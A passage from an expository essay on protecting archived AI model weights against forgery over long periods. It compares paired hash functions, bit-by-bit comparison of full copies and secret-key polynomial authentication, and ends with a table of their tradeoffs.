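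This makes a second hash function a good safeguard. By the last estimate, a typical hash function has a 71 percent chance of resisting second-preimage attacks for another century. If two functions each had that chance independently, the probability that both would fail within the century would be about 8 percent, compared with 29 percent for one. Related functions are more likely to fail together, so SHA-256 is better paired with SHA-3 than with SHA-512.

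Combining functions also makes renewal safer. If each function independently had a 1 percent chance of failing before a renewal, both would fail before the same renewal only once in 10,000 renewals. The chance of getting through 50 renewals safely would rise from 60 percent with one function to 99.5 percent with two. However, a custodian who forgets to renew will be late in replacing both functions.

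Surety's service used this approach from the start, computing MD5 and SHA-1 digests in parallel. In 2005, after Wang's attacks, it switched to SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 and offered to renew its customers' older records, according to Haber. Nobody had yet produced a SHA-1 collision, so using a second function had given Surety time to switch.

But two digests are weaker than one digest of their combined length. Many cryptographers had believed the two were equally strong, and a standard handbook suggested that the combined strength might be close to the product of the individual strengths. *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions. Application to Cascaded Constructions* disproved this in 2004 using Joux's method of chaining collisions.

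For two 256-bit functions, the forger needs 128 collisions in F, at about 2^128 trials each, and then a birthday search in G. The total is about

128 × 2^128 + 2^128 ≈ 2^135,

while a collision in an ideal 512-bit function would take 2^256. Only one of the functions has to use the block-by-block chain, so SHA-256 combined with SHA3-256 is still open to the attack. Each further 256-bit function multiplies the work by no more than about 256.

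The same weakness affects attempts to match given digests. Finding a file that matches both 256-bit digests takes about 2^257 trials instead of 2^512.

Joux found no published system that his attack would have broken, and 2^135 trials are still out of reach. Given his result, an archive should treat the second function as a backup in case somebody finds a flaw in the first. If it wants more strength against brute force, it should use longer digests, such as those of SHA-512 and SHA3-512, for which the attack would take about 2^264 trials.

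Joux could not say whether an attacker with shortcuts for both functions could combine those shortcuts. He thought it safer to assume that the pair is no stronger than its better member. Leurent and Peyrin's estimate for 2020 supports his caution, since it put a collision in both MD5 and SHA-1, the combination Surety abandoned, within reach of a well-funded attacker.

A second digest requires another pass over the file and 32 to 64 bytes of storage. It does not protect against a custodian who can replace both digests.

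### Comparing complete copies

An archive can avoid hash functions by keeping complete copies of the weights in several places and comparing them bit by bit. Advances in cryptanalysis don't affect this comparison. A dishonest maker gains nothing from preparing a second model with the same digest, because the custodians never compare digests. The archive can also use an intact copy to repair a damaged one, whereas a digest can only detect the damage.

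Keeping a full copy of a two-terabyte file takes about 60 billion times as much space as keeping its SHA-256 digest. Sending the file to another site at a billion bits a second takes about four and a half hours. That is practical for one model, but an archive of 10,000 of them would need 20 petabytes at every site. The custodians would also have to move everything to new storage media every few decades, and each move would give somebody a chance to substitute a different file.

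Checking a random sample of the bits would take less work but be much less likely to detect a forgery. If a forger had altered 1,000 of a trillion weights, a comparison of a million randomly chosen weights would miss the change 99.9 percent of the time.

When two copies disagree, comparison also can't show which is genuine, or whether either is. With more copies, the custodians can accept the majority version, but a forger who controls most of the sites can make the forged version the majority. The method therefore depends on having several independent custodians, which is hard to arrange for centuries. A single copy that everyone trusts would settle a dispute, but somebody would have to guard its two terabytes as carefully as they would have guarded the digest.

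### Hashing with a secret key

In *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), Mark Wegman and Larry Carter described a way to detect forgery without relying on a second copy or on a hash function whose security is unproved. They said it was secure even against an enemy with "infinite computer resources". A forger can still succeed by luck, but the owner can make that chance as small as they like.

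Bernstein (2003), in *Protecting Communications Against Forgery*, gives a simple version. The owner cuts the file into L blocks of 128 bits and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial:

m(x) = m1·x + m2·x² + … + mL·x^L.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with exactly 2^128 elements, one for each string of 128 bits. The owner chooses two random elements, p and k, keeps them secret, and records the tag

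a = m(p) + k.

To check the file later, somebody who knows p and k computes the tag again.

Suppose a forger knows the file and its tag, and replaces them with another file m′ of the same length and a tag a′. The old tag tells the forger nothing about p, because for every possible p there is exactly one k that would have given that tag. The forgery passes only if a′ = m′(p) + k. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

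m(p) − m′(p) − a + a′ = 0.

Since the files differ, this is a nonzero polynomial in p of degree at most L, so no more than L values of p satisfy it. The forger does not know which of the 2^128 possible values the owner chose, so the forgery succeeds with probability at most L/2^128.

A two-terabyte file has 1.25 × 10^11 blocks of 128 bits, or about 2^37. The chance of success is therefore at most about

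2^37 / 2^128 = 2^-91

per attempt, or one in 2.5 × 10^27. Bernstein imagines a forger who makes a billion attempts a second for a million years, which is nearly 2^75 attempts. Against this file, such a forger would still have less than one chance in 65,000. In practice a key holder must read the whole file to test each forgery. At one test an hour for 1,000 years, the chance falls to about one in 3 × 10^20.

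A faster computer or a better attack cannot improve these odds, because the proof relies only on counting the possible keys, but the keys must be truly random. Bernstein also describes a more convenient system that uses MD5 to generate many keys from one short secret, but without such a proof. An archive can avoid this problem by storing 32 random bytes for each file. The archive may use the same p for several files but needs a new k for each one, since two tags with the same k would reveal information about p.

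The method's weakness is that it depends on a secret. Anyone who learns p and k can alter the weights at will and then solve for one 16-byte block that restores the old tag, much as a forger can with CRC-32. A leak of the key might go unnoticed, and if the key holders lost it, the tag would become useless.

Outsiders can't check the result either, because, as Bernstein points out, only people who could have created a tag can verify it. The public would have to take the key holders' word that the file was genuine, and the key holders are best placed to forge it. The maker of the weights must not know the keys, or they could prepare two models with the same tag.

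An archive could reduce this problem by preparing ten independent keys, publishing the ten tags, and locking each key in a different vault. Once a century it would open one vault in public, let everyone check the file with that key, and never rely on the key again. Outsiders would still have to trust that nobody had opened the vault earlier.

Two sites that each hold a complete copy can use the same mathematics without keeping a long-term secret. They first freeze their copies, then publicly draw a random p and announce their values of m(p) at the same moment. If the copies differ, the values agree with probability at most 2^-91, so the sites exchange only 16 bytes instead of two terabytes. But a dishonest custodian could keep a genuine copy just to pass this test while running a different model.

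| Remedy | Attackers it resists | Upkeep | Dependence on institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Outsiders, if every renewal comes before a practical second-preimage attack | Reread the file and extend the record every few decades | High: needs an unbroken line of custodians and a trusted record of dates |
| Several hash functions | Outsiders and dishonest makers, until an attack defeats all the functions together | Little until one function weakens | Moderate: somebody must preserve the genuine digests |
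| Complete copies | Outsiders and dishonest makers with any amount of computing power, unless they control most copies | Replace storage media and compare the copies regularly | High: needs several custodians who do not collude |
| Secret-key hashing | Outsiders with any amount of computing power, as long as they do not learn the key | Guard the key without losing it | Very high: everyone must trust the key holders |
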